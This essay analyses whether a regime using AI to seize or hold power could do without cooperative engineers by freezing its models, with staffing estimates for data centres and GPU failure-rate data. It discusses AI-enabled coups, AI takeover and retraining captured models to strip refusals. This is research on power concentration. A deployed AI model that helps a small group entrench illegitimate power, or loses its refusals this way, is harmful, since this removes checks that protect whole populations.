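# Running existing AI without human engineers, compared with building better AI without them

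## Why does it matter whether engineers run AI or improve it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot depends on a lot of physical equipment and on the people who build, run and repair it. Some keep existing systems working by monitoring data centres, restarting crashed software and replacing broken parts. Others work on the next generation, training more capable models and designing faster chips. An ordinary technology company has little reason to distinguish sharply between the two groups.

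The distinction matters more in the study of how small groups seize and keep power. Regimes, meaning small groups that have taken or hold power without legitimate authority, have always needed other people's cooperation, and several researchers now argue that AI could remove that need. But AI itself depends on engineers, among other things. If a regime can stay in power with the AI it already has, it may need only the people who run that AI. Those people could be far fewer, and far easier to replace, than the people who improve it.

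### What an AI system runs on

The AI stack is everything AI depends on. The top layer is the model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Whoever holds the file of weights can copy it exactly, or store it and load it ten years later with nothing lost. Serving software loads the weights onto chips, splits a large model across several of them, queues incoming requests and sends back the answers. The chips are in servers in a data centre, which has its own cooling, networking and backup power.

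The chips that AI runs on depend on heavy industry. Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes the supply chain in *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Mines yield very pure quartz, factories turn it into silicon wafers, and lithography machines etch the wafers into chips. Power stations and a grid must supply electricity for all of this. The research group AI Impacts points out that only a few key players handle each step in making the most advanced graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for AI), that they are scattered across the world, and that much of their knowledge passes from engineer to engineer by apprenticeship.

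Training sets the weights. In its main stage, software shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this many times; Alibaba says the training text for its Qwen2.5 models came to 18 trillion fragments. Later rounds reward the model for solving problems or following instructions. People choose the data, design the network, keep thousands of chips working on one long calculation, and decide what to try next when the results are poor.

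Serving, also known as inference, means running the finished model. Chips use the model's weights to compute an answer to each request, and the weights don't change. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups might seize power, notes in passing that developers may accept huge training costs because they pay once and can then copy one skilled system across a whole workforce. Similarly, a regime needs engineers' cooperation to train the model, but once it has the weights, it has no further use for those engineers unless it wants better ones. A freeze is a decision to keep using the existing AI without trying to improve it.

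### Why rulers have needed other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists what states have drawn from their citizens, namely labour, taxes and military service. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and this limits its rulers in two ways. If rulers do too much harm to the population that soldiers and police come from, those forces might overthrow them or stand aside while somebody else does. Soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government depends less on its population. A government that lives on oil revenue can give its citizens less attention and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

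In their Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, public administration and cyber attack, and that controls robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they described such AI as far beyond what then existed. Armies and governments would face pressure to hand work over to it, if only because their rivals were doing so.

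The important question is then whom the systems obey. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect AI to obey a leader unconditionally by default, and they expect pressure to build systems that put the law first, but they worry that this pressure might fail. A head of state could demand systems that rank his orders above everything else, and a war or an emergency could cut scrutiny short. Nobody has clearly specified, either, what an AI system should do when the authorities disagree about what is legal. If the systems end up loyal to one person, they will carry out orders that soldiers and officials might have refused. Strikes will also lose their force because AI can do the strikers' jobs, and the leader can eventually discard even the allies who helped him into office.

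In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites Ghana, where military rulers handed power back after dissatisfaction spread across society. He suggests that with sufficiently powerful AI, such rulers might replace the people who refuse to cooperate. He also points out that a coup has never needed most of the army. A tenth may be enough if it can convince the rest that it has already won. Stopping a coup therefore depends less on how many soldiers disapprove than on whether enough of them refuse, openly enough, for others to join in. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally, similarly observes that highly advanced AI could let a small group do what once took numerous conspirators.

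Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, uses the same reasoning. It describes the need for cooperation as "a natural check" on illegitimate power. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. This would make the model part of the check, but whoever has the weights could change its behaviour with further training. Forethought warns that automated AI researchers could produce versions without guardrails. Without such a version, a regime that captured a model trained to refuse would need skilled people to retrain it before relying on it, though possibly only once.

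### The engineers who remain

A regime that replaces its soldiers and officials with AI still depends on the engineers who keep the AI working. If they stop, the surveillance, drones and automated ministries stop too. The engineer-refusal check is the limit on rulers that comes from these engineers' ability to refuse to work, leave or work badly.

Forethought partly addresses this. In one of its scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers, and the report sees few obstacles to executives automating AI development because they have so much control over their own organisations. If robots do the physical work too, nobody is left to refuse. But that is the end point. Before then, machines may take over different jobs at very different times, and a regime that can manage without some of those jobs doesn't have to wait until all of them are automated.

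Cotra's essay describes an even more extreme end point. By self-sufficient AI she means AI systems, together with the mines, factories, power plants and robots they need, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. A regime can get by with much less, because it has some loyal people and can pay or threaten others. Its position is closer to the weaker milestones Cotra proposes in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. These concern how many humans an AI population needs, and whether they must be specialists or could be unskilled people whom AI directs through cameras and earpieces. Cotra guesses that the number today is tens of millions. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. She is thinking of a takeover by AI systems, but the same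 reasoning applies to a human regime.

### Four kinds of work

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates maintaining, repairing and eventually replacing infrastructure from making more copies and inventing new technology. For a regime that worries about refusal, dividing the work into four kinds is useful. Such a regime might run a good model on 10,000 chips in a single data centre, with eight chips in each of its 1,250 servers.

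Operating AI means keeping a trained model answering requests on installed hardware, without changing its weights. If a server fails, for example, a person or program sends its requests to other machines and restarts whatever crashed with it. The regime has lost 0.08 per cent of its capacity, and probably no one outside the building can tell. Operators also keep the cooling and power steady and close security holes in the serving software.

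Repairing means restoring installed equipment with spare parts or parts taken from other machines. For example, a technician can replace a dead server's failed power supply with a spare. When the spares run out, the technician can take a power supply from another broken server, which leaves one server working and the other stripped for parts. Repairs can continue this way for some time, but the fleet shrinks. After a hundred servers have been used for parts, the regime has 9,200 chips left.

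Like-for-like replacement means making new copies of existing chips and equipment without improving the design. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at about five to seven years. At six years, the regime would need an average of roughly 1,700 new chips a year to keep its fleet at 10,000. It needs no chip designers for this, since the design exists, but it does need either a foreign supplier willing to sell or a working chip factory, along with wafers, chemicals and replacements for the factory's machines. A stockpile bought in advance would only postpone the problem.

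Advancing the frontier means training more capable models and designing and making better chips. Suppose a rival state brings out a much stronger model while all 10,000 of the regime's chips are working perfectly. The regime's model works as well as it did the day before, but the rival's is better at finding holes in the regime's computer networks or planning a campaign against it. To keep up, the regime needs researchers, chip designers and probably much more hardware. It can do without them if it keeps its current model and accepts the gap.

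Operating AI systems, repairing them and replacing hardware like for like all hold off physical decay, which happens whether or not anyone else is making progress. Building better AI is a response to competitors. This difference affects how soon a regime would suffer if different groups of workers refused to cooperate. If operators walked out, trouble could begin within hours or days, depending on how much of their work is automated. If repairers left, capacity would shrink as servers failed one by one. A refusal by chip makers might take years to have a noticeable effect, and a refusal by researchers would do no visible harm to a regime without serious rivals.

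Some work falls between running AI and improving it. Cotra mentions that AI systems could rewrite their own code, or distil themselves into smaller models, to fit more copies onto the same hardware. That would get more work out of existing chips without making any copy cleverer, and a regime could reasonably permit it during a freeze.

### What the claim assumes

According to this argument, rulers who are content to keep their AI as it is could do without willing engineers much earlier than rulers who need better AI. The argument depends on four premises.

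1. Operating and repairing need fewer people than advancing the frontier does. Headcounts from data centres, serving teams, AI laboratories and chip companies bear on this. So does a decision about where to stop counting, because a power station's staff keep the model running just as surely as the technicians do.

2. Those people are easier to replace, whether with loyal recruits, with coerced workers, or with AI and robots. The evidence includes what AI agents and robots can already do in a data centre, and what happened when governments faced technical workers who would not work. Numbers alone don't settle it. Fifty people who each know something nobody has written down may be harder to replace than five thousand electricians.

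3. The hardware lasts long enough. Failure rates, supplies of spares and the working lives of older machines all matter to this premise. If the chips give out before the regime is secure, it needs like-for-like replacement too, and then it matters whether making an old chip again takes fewer people than designing and making a new one.

4. Unimproved AI is enough to hold power. This turns on what the regime uses AI for, and on how quickly its opponents improve. A model that is good enough to watch a population that has nothing better may be no match for a foreign state that does.

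The words "much earlier" add a further condition, which is that a frozen regime could do without willing engineers long before a regime that keeps improving its AI could. All four premises could hold and the gap could still be small if AI learns to do AI research at about the same time as it learns to run a data centre. Cotra's own forecast suggests the reverse order, but it gives no separate date for running the machines that already exist. In another post for Planned Obsolescence, she defines adequacy as the point at which machines could keep a sector producing something, however badly, with no humans at all. She expects AI research to reach that point before AI production does, and says she would not be totally shocked to learn that research already has. But she uses "production" for everything involved in making and running AI systems, from chip factories and power plants to the finished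 service, which puts the technician with the spare power supply in the same category as the engineer who tunes a lithography machine.

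## How many people does it take to keep existing AI running?

About 500 people could run a very large AI data centre and its power plant in normal times, so a hundred such sites would need about 50,000. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI. The gap is mainly because Cotra's figure includes people who work far from the sites, such as miners in Chile, as well as on-site staff such as the technicians who replace broken fans.

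### Who does the work

The engineers who look after the serving software often work far from the chips. They watch for slow or failed answers, move requests away from faulty machines and install security patches. They also roll out new models and new versions of the software. These releases often break things, so freezing them would spare the engineers some work and some emergencies. If they all stopped working, automatic restarts might keep the service going for days or weeks, but a fault that the software couldn't handle could stop it within hours.

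Equinix, which has more than 260 data centres, says in its job guide *Inside the Data Center* that network engineers design, monitor and fix the links between machines and to the outside world. Large sites have spare routes, so one cut cable rarely matters. But a wrong setting that affects every route could disconnect the whole site in minutes, and the site would stay disconnected until somebody who understood the network came back.

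Technicians install and repair servers, storage and cabling by hand. A regime would feel the effects of losing them more slowly, over weeks or months, as broken machines accumulated. Large operators already tolerate some broken equipment. *The people challenge* (Ascierto, Brown and colleagues, 2021), a staffing forecast for the data-centre advisory firm Uptime Institute, describes a practice called "fail in place", which means leaving broken equipment where it is and dealing with it later.

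Cooling and electrical faults are more urgent. A data centre has hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that staff must replace as they break, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, an audit for the state's legislature. Electricians, pipefitters and facilities engineers test generators, clean filters, check pumps and repair leaks, and controls engineers program the systems that run the equipment automatically. Spare pumps and chillers might keep a data centre running for weeks without these workers. But if the last working pump stops, the chips must shut down within minutes or overheat. Ascierto and colleagues therefore assume that most data centres above 5,000 square feet need engineers, mechanics and ventilation technicians on site or on call day and night.

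The same round-the-clock list includes guards, who check badges, watch cameras and patrol the fence. The computers would run normally without them until somebody broke in, which might happen on the first night for a regime with many enemies. Soldiers could probably take over most of this work with little training.

Outside the data centre, power-plant operators watch the turbines and adjust their output, grid controllers match supply to demand minute by minute, and line crews repair storm damage. If the operators or controllers walked out, a blackout could follow within hours or days, whereas losing the line crews might not matter until the next storm. Data centres have backup generators, but these run only as long as somebody delivers fuel.

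A site could usually run longest without its parts suppliers, who make fans, pumps, circuit breakers and turbine blades. A regime with a full storeroom might manage without the suppliers for a year or more.

### How many people work at data centres

A typical data centre supports fewer than 200 local jobs, according to a US Chamber of Commerce figure reported in *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center powering the future* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026). Company representatives told JLARC staff that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre building may have about 50 full-time workers, or one for every 5,000 square feet. Some distribution centres have one for every 650 square feet. About half of the 50 are electricians, pipefitters, guards and others employed by contractors.

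AI campuses are much bigger than this, but their staff doesn't grow in proportion. Meta's *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025, updated March 2026) promises more than 300 operational jobs at a campus of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). JLARC says that a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about ten megawatts. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will have five gigawatts of computing capacity and about 1,000 operational jobs, or about 200 per gigawatt, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. An earlier plan had 500 operational jobs, so the expected staff has doubled while Meta's investment has grown fivefold.

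Oracle gives much higher numbers. Pitcock (2026) writes in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that the company expects to hire nearly 8,000 people for its AI data centres in Michigan, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin. He adds that sites typically reach more than a thousand jobs as their operations "begin, grow, and evolve over time", so that figure may include jobs added well after a site opens. Pitcock is a senior vice president at Oracle and was writing to persuade communities that data centres bring work, so he had good reason to choose a high number.

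In a 2025 fact sheet, Oracle promised nearly 1,700 on-site jobs across the campus in Abilene, Texas, and a possible 600-megawatt expansion nearby. The main campus will have 1.2 gigawatts, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, so the two sites together would employ about 940 people per gigawatt, roughly three times Meta's rate at El Paso. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has since pulled out of the expansion, so Oracle's figure is partly out of date.

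Official counts cover whole industries. The number of people working in American data centres rose from 306,000 in 2016 to 501,000 in 2023, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services* gives a preliminary figure of 453,300 employees for August 2026. That category includes data-processing and web-hosting firms, where many employees probably never work on a server.

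Ascierto and colleagues forecast that data centres worldwide would need nearly 2.3 million full-time workers by 2025. Most of these workers would operate existing sites, but some would design and build new ones. The forecast leaves out most software jobs. It is also based on what well-run, fully staffed data centres need, and Ascierto and colleagues say that many sites make do with less. A regime's minimum crew, the fewest people who could keep the work going, would presumably be smaller too.

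### A one-gigawatt campus

None of these figures covers everyone who keeps a large AI site and its power supply running, but together they allow an estimate. Suppose a campus has one gigawatt of installed, working computing equipment and its own gas-fired power supply.

The middle estimate for campus staff uses Meta's 300 jobs at El Paso, and the low estimate uses Hyperion's rate of 200 per gigawatt. The high estimate uses figures from Virginia, where JLARC counted over 8,000 full-time data-centre workers, including contractors. According to the Virginia Association of Counties, the state's roughly 340 data-centre buildings need about five gigawatts. That is about 1,600 people per gigawatt, although many of those buildings are much smaller than an AI campus and each needs its own crew.

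For the remote engineers who look after software and networks, the estimates separately assume 10, 20 and 40 posts staffed day and night. A week has 168 hours, so each post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays and illness are included.

Supplying power takes few people. A new gas plant in Georgia will produce 1,425 megawatts with about 30 permanent staff, according to Cook (2026), in *Oglethorpe Power Appoints Kiewit as EPC Partner for Monroe County Plant*. If cooling and electrical losses raise the campus's needs to 1,300 megawatts, one such plant is just enough. But turbines have to stop for maintenance, so the middle and high estimates assume two plants. The last row of the table is a guess at the work done by the turbine maker's service teams and a local grid crew, measured in full-time workers.

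| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus staff, including guards | 200 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Remote software and network engineers | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Power-plant staff | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Turbine service teams and grid crew | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| **Total** | **300** | **510** | **1,960** |

Most of the uncertainty is in the number of campus staff. For example, if Meta's 300 jobs leave out contractors, who make up half the workforce according to JLARC, the campus staff row would double and the middle total would rise to 810. Doubling the number of power plants again would add only 60 people.

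These are also normal crews working normal hours. Two people working twelve hours a day, seven days a week, could fill a post that usually takes five. A regime might get through a few weeks like that, but tired people make mistakes, which can be deadly around high-voltage equipment.

El Paso's staffing rate per megawatt is too low for small sites. The regime in the earlier example, with 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, might need 12 to 19 megawatts for its computers. At El Paso's rate it would employ four to six people, barely enough to keep one person on duty around the clock. Ascierto and colleagues point out that data centres of every size need workers such as hardware technicians and electricians. If the regime kept eight posts filled around the clock, two each for servers, for power and cooling, for software, and for security, it would need about 40 people. That is close to JLARC's 50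 for an ordinary building. A small site therefore needs many more people per chip than a giant campus, but still very few in total.

### Why the estimates differ so widely

Job estimates for the same site can differ widely. In January 2025, the guaranteed minimum at Abilene was 57 jobs (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). A spokesperson for Crusoe, one of the site's developers, expected more than 100, including turbine operators. By September, Oracle was promising nearly 1,700. The plans had grown in the meantime, but a developer also has reason to keep a binding guarantee low, while a company that wants a town's support has reason to mention every job it can.

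The count also depends on whether it includes contractors. The consultants who modelled Virginia's economy for JLARC put direct operations jobs at 4,400, because they left out contractors who work full time at the sites. JLARC's own count, which includes them, is over 8,000. The larger number is the better guide for a regime worried that workers will refuse to work, since an electrician employed by a contractor can walk out too.

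National figures depend even more on definitions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* reports 600,000 direct jobs in American data centres in 2023. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which the industry's association commissioned, gives 1,004,780 for the same year. PwC counted data-centre work wherever companies do it, including at firms that official statistics place in neighbouring industries. Both sources report a total of about 4.7 million jobs when they include those that data centres support elsewhere. This fits PwC's explanation that its wider definition moves activity between industries without adding any.

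Some of the supported jobs are at suppliers, such as the company that delivers replacement pumps. Others exist because data-centre workers spend their wages in shops and restaurants. The AI system would keep running if a nearby restaurant closed, but it might eventually stop if the pump supplier did. Economic studies add both kinds of job together, so their totals can't show how many people an AI system needs.

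Supplying an AI campus with electricity takes many more people than the staff of its power plants. The Georgia plant's 30 employees can keep it running partly because the turbine maker, GE Vernova, has agreed to provide service and parts for 20 years, which requires factories and travelling specialists. Hyperion will depend on ten gas-fired plants, as Blum (2026) reports in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*. At 30 people each, they would need about 300 permanent staff. But Entergy, the company that will supply the power, has about 12,000 employees, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana Breaks Ground on New, State-of-the-Art Generation Facilities*. They serve three million customers, so most of their work has nothing to do with Meta, but a strike by a few hundred of them in critical jobs could shut down the campus. The campus will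 also depend on people outside Entergy who produce the gas and pump it through the pipelines.

The biggest difference is between running data centres and building more of them. A single Virginia building may have about 1,500 people on site at the height of construction, but will later employ 50. Of the 74,000 jobs that JLARC's consultants attributed to the state's data centres, 59,000 came from the construction phase. Some of these jobs would remain in a freeze, because the construction figure includes some people who make and install computers, which companies typically replace every five years. But most of the construction-phase jobs existed because the industry was expanding.

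PwC's figures show the same pattern nationally. Between 2023 and 2024, direct employment rose by only 300 jobs, while jobs that depend on data centres' capital spending rose by more than 600,000. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each new megawatt takes about five person-years of skilled labour for the data centre and six for the generating capacity. A gigawatt of each would therefore take about 11,000 person-years. The middle crew in the table would need more than 20 years to do that much work.

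### Cotra and Lee on how many people AI needs

Cotra's guess of tens of millions comes from a debate about when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning able to keep copying itself indefinitely without people. Cotra points out that even very capable AI might not be self-sufficient. If everyone died while power stations still needed human maintenance, the AI might not get enough robots into place before the power failed.

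Her definition requires AI to survive, by maintaining and replacing its machines, and to grow, by adding more. Over longer periods, AI would also need new sources of energy and materials.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, assuming that companies automate software and physical work at the same time and that AI becomes much more intelligent. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. In his experience, physical technology takes longer to spread than people expect. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a human worker, he thinks it could take another 10 to 20 years to produce enough cheap and reliable ones.

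In Cotra's easier milestone, AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. She asks whether a thousand such people could do the physical work, with AI supplying the expertise of, say, a chip-factory engineer, many years before AI becomes fully self-sufficient.

Lee agrees that something like it could come a decade or more earlier if people were willing, though he hopes they wouldn't be. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand bodies were enough, he argues, AI could use a thousand unreliable robots and keep repairing them. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the work, with people filling the gaps, as they do in today's most automated factories. This leaves open whether only thousands of people would be enough to fill those gaps.

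Lee still says no, because the work robots can't do is scattered all over the world. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, cut timber and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables. A robot might do 99 per cent of each job, but a person has to be there for the rest, and somebody at a mine in Chile can't help with a cable in another country. He isn't sure whether this would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

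The phrase "tens of millions" comes up twice in the conversation with different meanings. Lee first uses it for a future society in which AI makes the decisions and directs people's work. Near the end, Cotra uses it for the people who sustain AI today, and Lee agrees. Cotra offers no calculation, and says she would like somebody to map the whole AI stack and track how the number changes.

PwC's figures allow a crude check on her guess. In 2024, each direct data-centre job was associated with about 2.8 others in the American economy, leaving out construction and other capital spending. If the same ratio held worldwide, the 2.3 million workers in the Uptime Institute forecast would imply a total of nearly nine million. That total includes data centres that have nothing to do with AI, builders whom a frozen system wouldn't need, and service workers such as waiters. But it largely leaves out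 foreign chip factories, their suppliers, and the farmers who feed all these workers. Tens of millions is plausible if all of these people count.

Lee's objection is strongest against AI that has to grow, or at least replace everything it uses. A regime that only wants to keep its present machines working already has the copper in its cables, and it needs the Chilean mine only when something wears out and there is no replacement in storage. But its turbines burn gas every day, so it needs the workers at the wells and along the pipelines from the start. Those workers are scattered in the way Lee describes.

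The number of people a regime needs therefore depends on how long it wants its AI to last. To get through a week, it needs the site's crew and whoever keeps the power and fuel flowing. To get through several years, it also needs factories that make pumps, breakers and turbine parts, unless it has stored enough of them. To keep going for decades, it needs chip factories, mines and the many trades that supply them. In that case, Cotra's figure of tens of millions of people may be the right order of magnitude.

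## How long would installed AI hardware last without new chips?

A large stock of AI chips could probably keep a model running for about ten years without replacements, if the stock included some surplus at the start and somebody kept repairing the servers. Recent evidence suggests that about one in a hundred fairly new chips fails permanently each year. But nobody has run today's chips for a decade, and electronics usually fail more often as they age.

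### What breaks in an AI server

A typical AI server has eight GPUs, each with its own fast memory, as well as ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies, and fans or pumps. Any of these can fail, but most faults do no lasting damage.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, sorts GPU faults by remedy. If a program tries to access memory it can't use, restarting the program is enough. An error in the link between two GPUs requires resetting the GPU. If a GPU disappears from the server's list of devices, the whole server has to reboot.

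GPU memory has some protection against wear. According to *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), recent Nvidia GPUs contain spare rows of memory and switch to one when a row goes bad. Once the spares in that part of the memory run out, the GPU reports a failure, and staff replace the GPU if the reports continue.

Technicians can swap a dead power supply, fan or network card without replacing the GPUs. Network links don't fail often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a figure from the Chinese company Alibaba that 0.057 per cent of server-to-switch links fail each month, or about 0.7 per cent a year. A site loses a GPU for good only when the chip, its memory or its circuit board fails and nobody there can fix it.

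Some faulty chips keep running but miscalculate without reporting an error. Meta (2025) says about one device in a thousand makes these silent errors, so a regime with 10,000 chips might have ten such chips. Some start making the errors only after months of use. A model running on a faulty chip could give wrong answers to thousands of people, and Meta says that tracing the cause can occupy hundreds of engineers. A regime without those engineers could still run automatic tests, as Meta does across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and scrap any chip that failed.

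### How many chips die each year

The best-known failure figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory caused 72. At that pace, those two causes would produce about nine interruptions a year per hundred GPUs.

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that the 9 per cent failure rate often quoted from Meta's data is based on stopped jobs, and that many of the GPUs involved would have worked again after a restart. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

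Lablup's newer cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, or about 22 a year per hundred GPUs. Llama 3's rate was 17, counting all 419 interruptions. Lablup's sample is too small to show that newer chips are less reliable, especially since three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Nvidia's H100 has memory errors about three times as often as the older A100.

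Replacements are a better measure of permanent loss. Zeoli reports that staff replaced six GPUs in total on Delta, the University of Illinois supercomputer that Cui and colleagues studied. The annual replacement rates were 0.36 per cent for A100s and 0.82 per cent for H100s. The H100 rate works out at two cards, so one more replacement would have raised it to 1.2 per cent.

Older chips can do about as well. Cao, Guo and colleagues (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026) served language models for a year on a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2018. They recorded 58 incidents. Resets fixed 50, and the other eight required new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. The GPU failure rate was therefore 0.8 per cent, although the team had stress-tested the chips and rejected weak ones before starting.

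The Titan supercomputer, which ran in the United States from 2012 to 2019, did much worse. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 4,220 had at least one serious failure in nearly seven years. That is about 3.5 per cent a year if every GPU was installed for the whole period. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links these failures to bad resistors on the GPU boards. The failures often led to replacement. Today's GPUs could have a similar weakness that hasn't appeared yet, and if a regime had bought all its chips at once, they would all share it.

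All these clusters had people to repair them. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failures of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and many of these failures required the vendor to make repairs. If each failure disabled one server and nobody fixed any, 22 to 46 per cent of the servers would be out of action within a year. A regime could lose far more capacity because it had nobody to make repairs than because its chips failed permanently.

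### Why training makes hardware look worse

A large training job requires thousands of chips to work in step, so one failure can stop them all. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) measured failures over 11 months on two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s. Jobs on eight GPUs averaged 47.7 days between failures, while jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours. The paper projects 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 GPUs.

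Bigger jobs are interrupted more often, even on equally reliable hardware, because they have more parts that can fail and stop them. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of network links that each last five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links, one will fail roughly every 26 minutes.

Serving is different because each copy of a model can run independently. The larger of Meta's two clusters had 6.5 failures per 1,000 days of server operation, and the smaller had 2.34. At those rates, the regime's 1,250 servers in the earlier example would have about three to eight failures a day. If each server ran its own copy of the model, a failure would stop only that copy until the server restarted.

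Models that don't fit in one server are more vulnerable. Each V100 had so little memory that Cao and colleagues spread one model across as many as 80 of them, and a fault in any of them could interrupt that copy. Other copies would keep running, and the working chips could resume once a spare replaced the broken one.

### Why companies replace chips that still work

Much of the public argument about how long AI chips last is about accounting. A company that buys a chip spreads its cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming a longer life therefore raises the profit a company reports this year.

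The investor Michael Burry accuses the big technology companies of doing this, and estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to the National Law Review, Burry thinks a life of two or three years is realistic, while Nvidia defends the four to six years that its customers assume. Fortune (2025) quotes another critic who puts a GPU's economic life at one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips every year. The companies also disagree with each other. In 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, isn't persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable.

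This dispute is mostly about when a chip stops being worth its electricity and floor space. A cloud company might scrap a working chip because a new one would earn more in the same slot, but a regime that can't buy new chips has no reason to do that.

Companies keep chips for a long time. Google's cloud service withdrew its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's withdrew the V100 after eight. Zeoli says neither company withdrew the chips because they had stopped working. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reportedly plans to keep offering A100s through 2029, about nine years after their launch, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 Could Remain in Active AI Use Through 2029*.

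This evidence suggests that GPUs can physically last longer than the five to seven years AI Impacts gives. It doesn't show how many of the original chips survived, since a company can keep a service running by replacing dead cards with spares.

Software support may end before the hardware fails. In August 2025, Nvidia ended support for the V100's generation of GPUs in new versions of CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its GPUs. A regime with a frozen model could keep using the old version, though it would have to find and fix security holes itself.

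### How quickly a fleet shrinks

If a fraction *f* of the working chips fails permanently each year, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*. At 3 per cent, slightly below Titan's rate, 86 per cent remain after five years and 74 per cent after ten. At 9 per cent, the misread Llama 3 figure, 62 per cent remain after five years and 39 per cent after ten.

Half are left when (1 − *f*)^*t* = 0.5, which gives *t* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *f*). That is about 23 years at 3 per cent and about seven at 9 per cent. At 1 per cent, which is closer to the replacement rates on Delta, it is 69 years.

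The 69-year figure is not credible because the formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of how chips age, describes a "bathtub curve" in which failures are common at first because some chips are defective, then stay low for years, and rise significantly after about seven to ten years of operation. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which models data centres in space, adds that equipment installed at the same time tends to wear out together, so repair crews face a surge of work.

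For example, suppose a fleet loses 3 per cent of its remaining chips each year for seven years, then 6 per cent in the eighth year, with the annual loss rising by another three percentage points every year after that. After ten years, 61 per cent of the chips remain, compared with 74 per cent if the loss had stayed at 3 per cent. Half are gone soon after the end of the eleventh year, rather than during the twenty-third. The rate of increase is invented, but any steep rise will matter more than whether the early losses were 1 per cent or 3.

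### Spares, stripped servers and surplus chips

A regime could delay the decline by storing spare chips. If it had 10,000 chips in use and lost 3 per cent of them a year, it would need 300 replacements annually, so 1,000 spares would keep the fleet at full strength for a little over three years. At a loss rate of 9 per cent, the spares would last about 13 months. This assumes that chips don't deteriorate in storage.

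Cheap parts may be just as important. Cao and colleagues' 128 GPUs were in 16 servers, each with two ordinary processors. If their eight hardware failures had each disabled a different server, and no new parts had been available, half the servers would have been out of action by the end of the year, even though only one GPU had failed.

A technician could have repaired most of the broken servers with parts from the others. Five servers would each have had one dead processor and one good one, and combining the good ones would have got two of the five working again. The remaining three could have supplied network cards and a GPU to the other broken servers, leaving 13 of the 16 running and 23 GPUs in reserve. Five spare processors, two spare network cards and one spare GPU would have kept all 16 running.

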